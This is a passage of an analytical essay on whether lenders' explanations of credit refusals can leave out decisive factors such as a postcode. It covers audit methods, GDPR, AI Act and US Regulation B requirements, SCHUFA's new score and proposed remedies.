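A lender that wants to keep its model secret might give the auditor a surrogate. Suppose the surrogate refuses people who have a low income, a short credit history and high card balances, and approves everyone else. It makes the same decision as the real model for 85% of applicants, close to the 89% for the earlier surrogate that did use the postcode. In the earlier example about ethnicity, the real model refuses 47.5% of minority applicants and 17.5% of the others, but this surrogate refuses exactly 10% of each group.

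In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues designed a test for surrogates that make a model look fairer than it is. An auditor compares the surrogate's errors in the two groups and flags the surrogate if they differ by more than a set amount. The auditor needs only the applicants' data, the real decisions and the surrogate, not access to the model. The rule above wrongly approves 79% of the minority applicants whom the lender refused but only 43% of the others it refused, a difference large enough to attract attention.

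Setting a threshold for suspicion is difficult because even a surrogate built in good faith makes errors. If those errors are equally common in both groups, they still shrink the apparent gap in approval rates. For example, if a surrogate approves 90% of the people the lender approved and 10% of those it refused, a real gap of 30 percentage points would appear as 24. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that no test can eliminate this kind of understatement as long as the real model treats the groups differently.

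In the experiments, a company that knew about the test could sometimes get around it. One real model, trained on the COMPAS data, had a gap of 21 percentage points. A surrogate showing no gap could pass when the threshold was loose, but halving the threshold raised the smallest gap that could pass to 11 points.

A strict threshold can also flag a surrogate that reveals the decisive factor. The earlier surrogate, which refuses everyone in a listed postcode, wrongly approves 11% of refused minority applicants and 51% of other refused applicants. Its errors are very uneven, but they exaggerate the gap between the groups. An auditor would have to check the direction of the errors as well as their size.

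### A different model after the audit

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can't tell from a company's answers whether they all come from a different model than the one used for real decisions. The auditor can make such a swap riskier by including real applicants whose results it already knows. If the model being tested would approve an applicant who was refused, it can't be the model that made that decision. But the company could use a substitute that reproduces all the decisions the auditor knows about and changes others.

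Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. In their setting, the auditor records the model's decisions on at most B people from a dataset. Afterwards the company may use any model that gives those people the same decisions. They measure the change in the gap between two groups' approval rates and prove that, whichever people the auditor picks, the company can increase the gap by at least

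(N − B) / s

where s is the size of the larger group and N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each group and the same refusal rates as in the ethnicity example. It could widen the gap by approving the 175 people it refused in the better-treated group and refusing the 525 it approved in the other, so N is 700. If the auditor checks 100 of these people, the lender can still raise the gap by (700 − 100)/1,000, or 60 percentage points, from 30 to 90. The auditor would have to check all 700 to rule out any increase.

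Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor whose sample must give a reasonably accurate estimate of the original gap. This requirement can make it easier for the company to change decisions undetected, because the auditor can't sample only the people whose decisions the company would most like to change.

The theorem is about fairness between groups, but explanations face a similar danger. A lender could show an auditor a model without postcodes and then use one that includes them. The 60-point figure is a worst case because it assumes that the company can build a model to produce any list of decisions. In experiments with logistic regression on the COMPAS data, companies had very little room left once the auditor had checked about 50 people.

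### An authority that can inspect the model

An authority with the formula, the applicants' files and records of past decisions can recalculate the applicant's score and confirm that it matches her refusal. It can then change each input in turn and compare the results with the reasons in her letter, and do the same for every other letter the lender has sent. Unlike an auditor that sees only the model's outputs, it can also check whether the model it is testing is the one that made the decisions, provided the records are genuine.

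Even this much access may not reveal whether a lender chose its explanations dishonestly. In an experiment by Hinns and colleagues, an imaginary company explained a model's predictions with counterfactuals. It claimed to choose those with the fewest changes, but it also avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who reran the stated procedure on ten people found nothing wrong. Among 100 people, eight had received a counterfactual that was worse by the company's own standard.

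The first ten cases looked normal because many counterfactuals change the same number of inputs, so the company could usually find a harmless one that ranked just as high. Statistics on explanation quality weren't much help either. Hinns and colleagues ran the software with many random seeds, both with and without the forbidden inputs. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the version that avoided those inputs needed fewer changes on average.

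Cherry-picking is harder to detect when the auditor has less access. If the company shares its code but not its random seeds, the auditor can't reproduce the exact explanations, and ordinary variation can hide a deliberate choice. If the auditor has only the explanations, detection is possible in principle but almost never in practice. At every level of access, the company may have tried other methods and discarded the results. Rerunning the stated procedure can show that it could have produced an explanation, but not that the company tried nothing else.

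These limits apply to cherry-picking, which depends on how the company made its choice, whereas an omission depends only on the model and the letter. The authority in this experiment could have changed only the sex, relationship or marital status of each of the ten people and checked whether the result changed. It would not have needed the company's seeds, stated standard or motives.

### Which results fit a real credit model?

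Many retail banks still use scorecards, which resemble the loan formula with more inputs. Hinns and colleagues describe this as an industry custom, not a legal requirement. The most pessimistic results mostly don't apply to scorecards. Günther and colleagues assume that the model might be arbitrarily complicated, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's lower bound requires at least one continuous input, while many scorecards sort income and age into a few bands. A lender also can't easily swap one scorecard for a very different one that agrees with it on dozens of varied cases.

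But the applicant benefits from this only if she knows that her lender uses a scorecard and roughly what goes into it. If she has only a letter, she can't tell what the lender uses, and the results about complicated models describe her position well.

The theorems fit much better when a lender uses hundreds of decision trees or a neural network with hundreds of inputs. No real model is infinitely flexible, so the theorems somewhat overstate the difficulty. The lower bounds for audits also show only that some model would defeat the auditor, which may not be the model a particular lender uses. Still, an applicant could rely on a limit to the model's complexity only if the lender told her what the limit was.

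Testing pairs of applications requires the fewest assumptions about the model. It works for a scorecard, a decision forest or a neural network, as long as the model gives the same answer each time and the lender answers truthfully. If a language model's answers vary, the auditor has to repeat each test and may learn only how often a factor matters.

The table assumes that the lender's individual statements are true.

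| Who is checking | What they can detect | What they can miss | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recipient with one letter | Almost nothing about omissions | Any missing decisive factor | Already knowing most of the model |
| Recipients who pool their letters | Contradictions that show something is missing; a suspected factor that fits the decisions better than the stated reasons | Which factor is missing, if nobody suspects it; most omissions by a complicated model | Many similar cases, preferably including approved applicants |
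| Auditor who can query the model | Every decisive factor for an applicant whose file it has | A different model in real use | Truthful answers; knowing which inputs to change together |
| Authority that can inspect the model and records | Every decisive factor, and letters or decisions that don't match the model | Explanations the lender tried and discarded; its motives | Genuine and complete records; knowing which inputs to change together |

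## Would such an explanation satisfy the law?

An authority that can run the lender's model will find that the letter citing credit history and card balances leaves out the applicant's postcode. It can act only if the omission breaks a rule. None of the leading judgments or settlements depended on an explanation that was true but left out the decisive factor, so most of the answers have to come from the wording of the rules.

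### The letter under the GDPR

If the applicant lives in the EU and asks for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, the CJEU requires the lender to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. She could not learn from the letter that the lender had used her postcode or that it had taken off 30 points for it. This is a clear breach, although no court has ruled on the exact point.

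Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses support the same conclusion. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), they call for a company to disclose which categories of data it used and why it thought them relevant. State and colleagues describe these items as suggestions for good practice, which gives the items less weight than the judgment.

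A more careful lender could at least disclose that it used her address. It could enclose a general sheet saying that it considers income, credit history, card balances and address, and advise her that she would have got the loan with a longer credit history and lower card balances. The CJEU said that a national court could accept a statement of how a variation in someone's data would have changed the result, and this advice is one. But it covers only one of the variations that mattered, and she still couldn't tell how her address had affected her score. The lender would probably lose in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice now requires a credit bureau to explain how it weighed types of data against each other, but the question is open elsewhere.

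Some national courts had required less. Górski cites a 2023 Amsterdam judgment and a similar Austrian decision under which a company had to disclose only each factor's weight across all cases. This weight is commonly measured by the average size of an input's SHAP value. In the loan model, that average is 10 points for income, 9.6 for postcode, 7.5 for credit history and 7.2 for card balances. Income would head the list, although it counted in the applicant's favour. Such an answer has probably been inadequate since the CJEU's 2025 judgment, which concerns how a company reached a specific result.

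### The same letter in the United States

Under Regulation B, the notice must include every principal reason. The official commentary accepts two ways of ranking the reasons, comparing the applicant either with everyone who applied or with people who barely passed. For a formula that adds up points, the first comparison gives exactly the SHAP values with all applicants as background data. Her postcode ranks first in that comparison if 20% of applicants live in the listed postcodes, and it also ranks first in the second. A notice that omits her postcode is therefore unlawful whichever comparison the lender uses.

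If 80% of applicants live in the listed postcodes, the comparison with all applicants puts her postcode last of the three. The lender could then send the same letter and point to the commentary. Her finances, the formula and the refusal would be the same, and only other people's addresses would differ. She could reply that a deduction is a principal reason if she would have got the loan without it. That is a good argument, but she would probably lose because the statute protects lenders that rely on the commentary in good faith.

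### "Main elements" and consumer credit

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to learn the "main elements of the decision taken", though they may not yet be able to use this right. The largest deduction from her score is a main element in any ordinary sense of the words.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, read Article 86 more strictly. One of them, a lawyer, translated the Act's provisions into technical properties. They think the article requires "no false negatives", meaning that an explanation may leave out only inputs that made no difference to the result. They don't think it requires what they call completeness, an account of the model's full reasoning. The lender's letter would fail their test. But they also think Article 86 requires explanations to be short, and an explanation of a model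 with hundreds of relevant inputs can't meet both requirements.

Sovrano and colleagues then scored common explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers revised each one. SHAP got 5 for avoiding false negatives, while anchors and a counterfactual program called DiCE got 3. These scores describe methods in general. If a lender used SHAP but compared the applicant only with her neighbours, her postcode would still get a value of zero. The researchers warn that a good score does not prove compliance.

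They name credit scoring as an example of a system covered by the Act's duties. Górski disagrees that Article 86 applies to it, because he thinks the Consumer Credit Directive already provides the same right. He seems to be right about ordinary consumer loans. For those loans, the answer depends on what the Directive means by the "logic" of the processing and its "effects" on the decision, which Górski notes could be anything from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. He proposes using the GDPR as a guide because its language is so similar. The phrase "actually applied" would then probably carry over to the Directive.

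The Directive also gives a lender a reason not to disclose the list of postcodes. Article 18(3) requires the lender to assess applicants on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It is doubtful whether other people's defaults count as the applicant's circumstances. If the applicant knew about the list, she could argue that the lender should not have used it at all.

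### The other omissions

Most of the other omissions differ from the letter in a way that matters legally. The lender compared the applicant with her neighbours only to explain her score, not to calculate it. If the lender reports that her postcode contributed nothing and does not say whom it compared her with, she will conclude that her address played no part. If it names the group, it can at least argue that the explanation satisfies the law. American lenders would find that harder to argue, because the commentary accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of the two methods it describes.

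A rule that holds for 95% of cases has a different problem under the GDPR. It describes a pattern in the lender's decisions, but the lender made them by adding up points. A surrogate has the same problem if the lender presents it as the actual model.

The rules refer to "factors" and "elements" but do not specify whether a postcode split across ten database columns counts as one factor or ten. It is also unclear whether a broad label such as "residential information" is specific enough. Regulation B requires specific reasons, which counts against that label, but the commentary allows "length of residence", which helps the lender.

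In the table, "authority" marks answers that follow from the words of a court or regulator, and "inference" marks readings that no court has tested. In every row except the second, 20% of applicants live in listed postcodes.

| What the lender sends | GDPR: "procedure and principles actually applied" | AI Act: "main elements" | Regulation B: "principal reasons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history and card balances as the reasons | Clearly unlawful (authority) | Clearly unlawful (inference) | Clearly unlawful (authority) |
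| The same letter, where 80% of applicants live in listed postcodes | Clearly unlawful (authority) | Clearly unlawful (inference) | Apparently allowed (authority) |
| Advice to improve both, plus a general list of inputs | Arguable (inference) | Arguable (inference) | Clearly unlawful (authority) |
| SHAP values against her neighbours, with the comparison unstated | Clearly unlawful (inference) | Clearly unlawful (inference) | Clearly unlawful (authority) |
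| A rule that holds for 95% of cases | Clearly unlawful (inference) | Clearly unlawful (inference) | Clearly unlawful (authority) |
| Top four reasons, with the postcode in ten columns | Arguable (inference) | Arguable (inference) | Arguable (inference) |
| "Residential information" | Arguable (inference) | Arguable (inference) | Arguable (inference) |
| The postcode, but not the ethnicity it stands in for | Apparently allowed (inference) | Apparently allowed (inference) | Apparently allowed (inference) |
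| A language model's reasons without the postcode, where a rerun shows it was decisive | Clearly unlawful (inference) | Arguable (inference) | Arguable (inference) |

The row on ethnicity covers only the duty to explain what the formula did. Discrimination law governs whether the lender may use a list of postcodes that disadvantages one ethnic group more than others.

A language model does not assign points that can be ranked, so it is harder to identify the principal reasons for its decision. None of the rules covers a lender that knows how often the postcode mattered but not whether it mattered for this applicant.

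### Intent, ignorance and the burden of proof

Intent mainly affects the penalty. Article 83 of the GDPR requires authorities to consider intent when they decide on a fine, and American courts consider it when they set punitive damages under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Regulation B excuses an "inadvertent error" in a notice. The error must be mechanical, electronic or clerical, and the lender must show that it was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A mistake about what the law requires does not qualify. This defence would hardly help a lender whose software ranked the ten postcode columns separately, because the software did what the lender had set it to do. An omission by a language model looks more like an electronic error, but a lender that had never tested the model's reasons could not point to any procedure for catching such omissions.

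Not understanding how a model reached its decision is also a weak defence. Complexity is no excuse under the CJEU's judgment, and Regulation B makes no exception for lenders that don't understand their own models, even with the circular withdrawn.

The burden of proof seems to favour applicants in the EU, because Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data fairly and transparently. In practice, the company has to demonstrate this only after somebody asks, and an applicant who receives a plausible letter has no obvious reason to complain. An American applicant who sues has to prove that her notice was inaccurate. She can demand the lender's records once the case is under way, and Regulation B makes lenders keep them for 25 months, but she needs some ground for suspicion before she can sue.

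### What other fields of law require

Explanations also matter to people inside the lender. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares company law, data protection, product safety and product liability. It concludes that each field needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods do not fully satisfy any of the four.

Company directors remain responsible for decisions they base on a model. Germany's Federal Court of Justice said in its 2011 ISION judgment that directors who rely on outside expertise must choose an independent and qualified expert, supply all the relevant information and check whether the advice is plausible. Legal scholars generally apply these conditions to AI models, though some think directors can check plausibility by comparing the output with their own experience. Fresz and colleagues reply that a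 director has to examine the reasoning itself for wrong assumptions and gaps. To reject a recommendation that rests on something like gender, a director needs an explanation that is correct and complete. The letter the lender sends to applicants would therefore be inadequate for its own directors.

Data protection law deals with decisions about individuals, so the explanation has to cover the applicant's own case, and the lender can compute it when she asks. Fresz and colleagues doubt that a counterfactual alone gives her enough to object to the decision. They relied partly on the 2023 opinion of an adviser to the CJEU, who wanted detailed explanations of both the method and the reasons for a result. The Court's later judgment was more accepting of counterfactuals.

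Product safety and product liability concern the model as a whole, since a manufacturer has to find defects before they hurt anyone. The EU's new liability directive treats software as a product, but it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a refused loan.

### Could she contest the refusal?

In EU law the purpose of an explanation is part of the legal test, because the CJEU held that the information must enable a person to contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues define what contesting a decision involves. Let y be 1 if the applicant would in fact repay and 0 if she would not. Let x be her true data and p(x) the true probability that someone with those data repays. The lender has only the data on file, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂. With a threshold τ, there are three decisions to compare:

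- the normatively correct decision is d* = y;
- the epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise;
- the actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, meaning that the lender has misjudged what the applicant will do. It is epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x), meaning that the lender has misjudged what the applicant's data justify, given the risk it chose to accept. Both definitions hold the lender to its own standards, which is sensible because most disputes never reach a court.

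They also define a much weaker condition, "somewhere contestable", which a decision meets if the model makes an epistemically wrong decision about at least one possible person within a small distance of the applicant. They prove that common explanations usually establish no more than this, even when the recipient's intuitions are correct.

A counterfactual explanation might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan at another address. If addresses have no bearing on repayment, she and an otherwise identical applicant at that address should get the same decision. The lender would treat them differently, so it must be wrong about one of them. But its mistake may be approving the other applicant, in which case both should have been refused.

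The result for LIME is even weaker. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, some of the model's estimates for nearby cases are probably wrong, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. An anchor can conflict with a reason that people accept as sufficient, such as a very high salary. If the anchor and that reason apply to enough of the same people, the model decides some nearby case wrongly, but not necessarily the recipient's.

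Three other kinds of evidence could overturn a decision: evidence that the lender had wrong data, that the applicant has relevant information the model never considered, or that equally good models disagree about her. If 100 equally well-supported models split 70 to 30, at least 30 of them are wrong whichever answer is right. So if her data are accurate and there is no reason to think the lender's model is better than the rest, the chance that the lender's decision is epistemically wrong is at least 30%.

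Although naming the postcode would not have won her case on these facts, leaving it out could harm her on others. Suppose she has moved house and the lender still has her old address. With the correct postcode she would score 70 and get the loan, so she has a decisive ground for challenge. But the letter gives her no reason to check the address on file. It directs her to her credit history and card balances, and proving that one of those was wrong would raise her score only to 55. She also can't offer evidence against a factor she doesn't know the lender used.

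Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections aside. Someone who thinks nobody should be refused a loan because of their neighbours is challenging the lender's rule, and to do that she mainly needs to know that the rule exists.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that using explanation methods alone is not an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. The CJEU seems less demanding, since it said a counterfactual could be enough, but the difference is smaller than it looks because Freiesleben and colleagues mostly test whether information is enough to overturn a decision. A right to contest plausibly requires only enough information to trigger a review, which is the standard Huang and Grote use.

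### What counterfactuals can support

By the lower standard, the right counterfactual can be very useful, even if another one involves a smaller change. Huang and Grote hold that a person may contest a refusal that depended on race, even if race was not the main reason. Their view extends to any factor that the decision-maker is not allowed to consider. Whether that includes the applicant's postcode depends on what the law lets a lender use.

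Combinations of protected characteristics make this harder. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Neither characteristic is then a decisive factor by the definition used here, so an explanation could be complete without mentioning either. Ruling out discrimination would require testing every combination, which means three tests for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

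Counterfactuals also help when a model is reliable in general but wrong about one person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model rates a vegan as likely to develop chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can object only if he learns that his diet made the difference, and he needs some medical knowledge to see why that matters. The loan applicant might similarly know that most defaults in her postcode followed the closure of a factory where she never worked.

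Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding mistakes in the data. A woman whose bank has recorded her debts wrongly will notice the error only if the counterfactual she receives happens to concern her debts. Showing her the file would be an easier way to let her find it.

### What legal experts thought

State and colleagues contacted about 30 people who work on the GDPR and automated decisions, and obtained nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank's model, a random forest trained on German credit data, had refused two customers, one rightly and one wrongly.

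Each expert saw global SHAP values, which describe the model as a whole, and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The three were local SHAP values, counterfactuals from DiCE, and rules from LORE, which gives one rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite result.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
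|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE rules | 4 | Disagreed or undecided | Opinions varied |

State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. One expert thought the counterfactuals would please a customer but did not help assess the risk of discrimination. The answers were much the same whether the bank had refused the customer rightly or wrongly.

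The numbers are far too small to rank the methods. The study is relevant because it assumed that the bank gave truthful explanations and was not trying to manipulate anything. The experts were still sceptical, mainly because they found the explanations hard to understand and thought they gave too little information. A lender that left out a decisive factor would add to these problems.

### Can post-hoc explanations comply at all?

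Bordt and colleagues think that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve what the law wants from them when the parties' interests conflict. Their argument has five steps:

1. The decision-maker and the recipient want different things from the explanation.
2. The law's aims, such as trust, contesting a decision and doing better next time, all presuppose that the explanation is true.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so many explanations are equally defensible.
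4. The decision-maker chooses among them when it chooses the method, its settings, the model and the background data.
5. An examiner without access to the model can't test the result, and one with access would do better to test the model directly.

They add that people who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to explain themselves honestly. But a refusal letter is usually a single exchange.

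The experts in the other study were less sure that interests conflict. They raised no such concern in the questionnaires, and they disagreed about it in the interviews. But they were playing the role of the bank's adviser, which may have affected their views.

The argument that there is no single true reason is somewhat weaker than it was in 2022. Bordt and colleagues wrote before the CJEU had interpreted the GDPR, and the draft AI Act they discussed did not contain Article 86. The Court has since asked companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, which they can do without finding one true reason. There is a definite answer to whether the postcode lowered the applicant's score by 30 points and, even for a neural network, to whether another postcode would have reversed the decision.

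Their point about the decision-maker's choices holds up better. Regulation B's two ranking methods give lenders just such a choice, with official approval.

Górski reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that explanation methods were developed for the people who build models, while consumers need knowledge they can act on, which lists of weights don't provide. A company that hands over such output therefore complies only in form, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". He proposes reading the existing right broadly, so that it covers a justification as well as a technical explanation. He notes that we expect a judge to give facts, rules and an argument that connects them to the result, but not to describe how her neurons fired.

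This is persuasive about what people find useful, but it would make omissions easier. Lawyers know that a judge's stated reasons may differ from what moved her, and Górski builds on that distinction. A lender could write an excellent justification for refusing the applicant by citing her credit history and card balances, much as Zhou and Joachims could for most of the decisions they tested. Unless the justification has to match what the model did, it protects the applicant less than the weights would.

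The opposing view is that the GDPR and Regulation B already demand accuracy, and that anyone who can run the model can check whether a letter complies. On this view, bad letters persist because nobody checks them, and the remedy is to enforce existing rules. Bordt and colleagues themselves note that authorities enforce the GDPR weakly. The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest also supports this position, since the attorney general challenged the company's notices under existing law.

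This answer works well for the plain letter, which violates the GDPR and usually Regulation B. It is less convincing for the arguable cases, where an authority might check every letter and still not know which ones to reject. It fails for an American lender if most of its applicants live in the listed postcodes, because an examiner could recalculate the applicant's score, confirm that her postcode decided the case, and still find that the lender had followed the official method.

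## What would close the gap?

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed remedies at every stage, from the design of the model to the penalty for an inadequate explanation letter. Some would reveal the postcode even when the lender follows Regulation B's official method. The remedies differ in which omissions they prevent, what drawbacks they have and which problems they leave unsolved.

### Models simple enough to read

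The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should make important decisions with models people can understand, instead of trying to explain models they can't. Günther and colleagues quote her warning that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". She reasons that an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. If explanations sometimes disagree with the model, some people receive wrong ones and can't tell that they are wrong.

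Günther and colleagues make a related conjecture that a model can have useful post-hoc explanations for everyone only if it is already simple. They prove one version of this for tabular data. As a milder remedy, they suggest that a lender could add information about the model to its explanations, such as how stable the model's decisions are when someone's data change slightly.

If the lender in the loan example published its formula, the applicant could check the letter about credit history and card balances against it and find the decisive factor herself. She still wouldn't know why the formula included her postcode, or whether it was a proxy for something else. A formula with 300 inputs would be just as easy to calculate, but hardly anyone would read it. A bank may also choose not to publish even a simple model. Górski notes that banks value interpretable models mainly because their own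 staff can use the interpretability to improve them.

The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, so the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid. Rudin disputes this for data whose inputs are already meaningful, such as income and debts. In one of Bordt and colleagues' experiments, a linear model was about as accurate as a random forest. But that dataset was small, and a bank with millions of records might find a larger difference.

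### SCHUFA's points

SCHUFA has tried something close to Rudin's proposal. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a score based on twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. The score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for each criterion. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. Consumers now see the same score as companies.

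The points are public. According to SCHUFA, someone who has lived at her address for 20 years gets 94 points for it, while someone who moved in within the past seven months gets none. SCHUFA gives up to 69 points for the age of a person's oldest bank contract. It gives 99 points to people with at most one enquiry from outside banking in the past year, such as one from an online shop, and none to those with four or more.

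This is far more than SCHUFA's letters of 2023 contained, but it still doesn't identify a decisive factor. Suppose a customer has four such enquiries and scores 640. Without them she would score 739. If the bank requires 700 points, she was refused because of the enquiries, but if it requires 750, she would have been refused anyway. She can't tell which from SCHUFA's published points alone, because the bank sets the threshold. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, lists how people can learn what the score did to their application among the problems lawmakers still have to solve.

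A bank that hasn't switched to SCHUFA's new score may also refuse her because of a score she has never seen. SCHUFA has said that around 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores were using the new one, and that it expected about half of its customers to use it by the end of 2026.

vzbv examined complaints that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. The sample can't show how common the problems are. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. Others said they lost points for switching to a cheaper bank or phone contract, or received only general answers when they asked about their scores. Many of the complaints are about whether the criteria are sensible, and people could make them only because SCHUFA had published the criteria. That is a point in favour of readable models.

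Proxies remain a problem, because an explanation could list all twelve of SCHUFA's criteria, with every point, and never mention age. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not criteria (Biallo, 2026). But a bank contract must be at least 20 years old to earn the full 69 points, and SCHUFA counts only contracts that involve a credit risk. Since minors can't normally borrow, almost nobody under 38 can have a contract that old. A 22-year-old told an advice centre that the score penalised him for circumstances that came with his age.

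The score also illustrates the objection that people will game a model they understand. Some of vzbv's complainants felt they had to avoid switching providers to protect their points. Staying with a provider makes them no more likely to repay a loan, so the score becomes less accurate while they pay more for electricity. Paying off a credit card, by contrast, does reduce the risk. The objection is therefore strongest against criteria that merely correlate with repayment, and a lender could partly answer it by choosing criteria that affect the risk itself.

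### Rules that take the choice away

A lender can leave out the postcode by choosing a convenient method, comparison group or set of database columns. The law could prescribe these instead, but it could prescribe the wrong ones. For example, if every lender had to compare each applicant with all applicants, and 80% of applicants lived in the listed postcodes, the postcode would still rank last in the explanation. The applicant would still not learn why the lender refused her, even though the lender had no discretion to abuse.

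It would be safer to prescribe a direct test for decisive factors:

1. Treat all the columns that store one fact about the applicant as a single input.
2. Change each input in turn, leave the others alone and run the model again.
3. Report every input whose change reverses the decision.
4. If there are none, report the smallest combinations that do.

For the loan applicant, the third step always gives the postcode, wherever other people live. The fourth step matters for someone with all four marks against her and a score of 20. No single change raises her score to 60, but three pairs of changes do, each combining the postcode with one other input. She would learn that no two changes to her finances could get her the loan at her present address.

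The drafters would still have to decide which other incomes or addresses the lender must try and, for a language model that gives varying answers, how many runs are enough. A rule written for scorecards would become as outdated as the commentary to Regulation B seems to be.

Germany has partly closed the gap with its new provision on scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. Anyone who creates a score must disclose on request the personal data and criteria behind it, and how they weigh the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). This may help settle how detailed SCHUFA's explanations must be, a question the Federal Court of Justice left open in October, according to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026).

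The provision doesn't prescribe a test like the one above, so omissions remain possible. For example, the man with a good income, a short credit history and a listed postcode scores 55. The lender could name all four criteria but give weights only for the heaviest two, postcode and income. He would know that credit history counted, but not that a longer one would have got him the loan. § 37a also leaves grouping unsettled, since it doesn't define "criteria" or "categories". In comments to the Bundestag, the German parliament, on an earlier draft, vzbv had asked for clear definitions of both words so that people could trace their scores to specific conduct.

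It does ban some inputs outright, including age, sex, payments into and out of bank accounts, and address data. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by its legal affairs committee, explains the last ban. The previous law allowed address data as long as a score did not rely on them exclusively, and the committee thought this made evasion possible. The lender in the loan example would have satisfied the old rule because it also used income, credit history and card balances. Under the new rule, it probably couldn't use its postcode list in Germany at all.

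Bitkom (2026), the digital industry association, criticised a ban without exceptions. A lender that broke the ban would also have a stronger reason than before to leave the postcode out of its letters. It is unclear whether the time someone has spent at an address counts as address data. If it does, SCHUFA will have to drop one of its twelve criteria.

The Bundestag committee expected these rules to be cheap, costing the dozen or so affected companies a total of €131,000 once and €346,000 a year. It assumed that companies already answer such requests and mainly need to store the information for longer. It also assumed 20,000 challenges a year at 15 minutes each, including the time to fetch the data and write a reply. That seems too little time to seriously reconsider a decision.

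### A question the lender can't choose its answer to

The applicant could do some of the work herself if she had a right to ask about a particular factor:

"Would another postcode have changed this decision, if everything else had stayed the same?"

With the loan model, the applicant could expose the omission just by asking whether an unlisted postcode would have changed the decision. The lender would run her file again with such a postcode, get a score of 70 and have to answer yes. If she asks for reasons in general, the lender can choose among several true answers, but this question has only one. The lender must either reveal the decisive factor or make a false statement, which anyone with access to the model could disprove.

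She can't ask about the postcode unless she thinks of it, and the lender's letter gives her no reason to. A list of the inputs would solve this, and § 37a now requires one for German scores. With the list, she would need at most four questions. With 300 inputs, she would need software to ask about all of them, and the lender might as well run the direct test itself.

The question also has to be about a fact, such as where an applicant lives, and not about one of the ten database columns that might store it. Asking about one factor at a time misses combinations. The applicant with a score of 20 would hear "no" four times and might conclude that nothing could have helped her. The loan model has only six pairs of inputs, but a model with 300 inputs has 44,850.

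The negative results of Günther and colleagues concern how a complicated model treats other people, so they are less discouraging here than they sound. The applicant is asking about her own case, and the lender can answer that question no matter how complicated the model is.

Lenders would object that answering questions reveals their formulas. If the lender replied with scores, the applicant could work out the entire loan formula from just five, her own and one for each changed input. Yes-or-no answers reveal much less, and the lender could limit each person to questions about her own file. It would have to check her identity so that nobody else could use the questions to learn about her finances.

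The gaming objection is also weaker here than for a published model. A lender can verify an address or a credit history, so an applicant gains little by lying about either. The lender has more reason to be cautious about inputs it does not verify, such as an applicant's estimate of her monthly spending.

### Access for authorities and auditors

An auditor with the model and the records can check whether the lender's answer is true, which an applicant can't do. If 5% of a lender's letters omit a decisive factor, an auditor who checks 59 letters at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the share is 1%, the auditor needs to check 299 letters for the same chance. Checking 59 letters takes fewer than 300 runs of the loan model. Without access to the records, the auditor would also have to make sure that the model being tested is the one the lender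 uses.

Most of the expense is in setting up and supervising the auditors. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, proposed independent testing bodies for scores. In comments published in the Lobbyregister, the public register of lobbying, the German Bar Association was sceptical because data protection authorities would have to oversee these bodies and might not have enough capacity. The association was more open to reports by neutral experts, but thought only the authorities were suited to commission them. An auditor chosen and paid by the lender would cost the public less but would have a reason to be less thorough.

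The law already provides some basis for access. Górski points to Article 74(13) of the AI Act, which lets market surveillance authorities obtain source code. Secrecy is manageable because the CJEU already requires courts and authorities to weigh trade secrets case by case. Privacy needs more care because an auditor would see the files of people who never complained. German companies need to keep the information behind a score for only one year, and the Bundestag committee says they may use it solely to meet their disclosure duties. A cautious company might cite that restriction to resist a broader audit.

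Inspection catches the most kinds of omission, but it enforces only existing rules, so it can't stop omissions that Regulation B allows. The lender could also change its model the day after an inspection.

### What a cryptographic proof establishes

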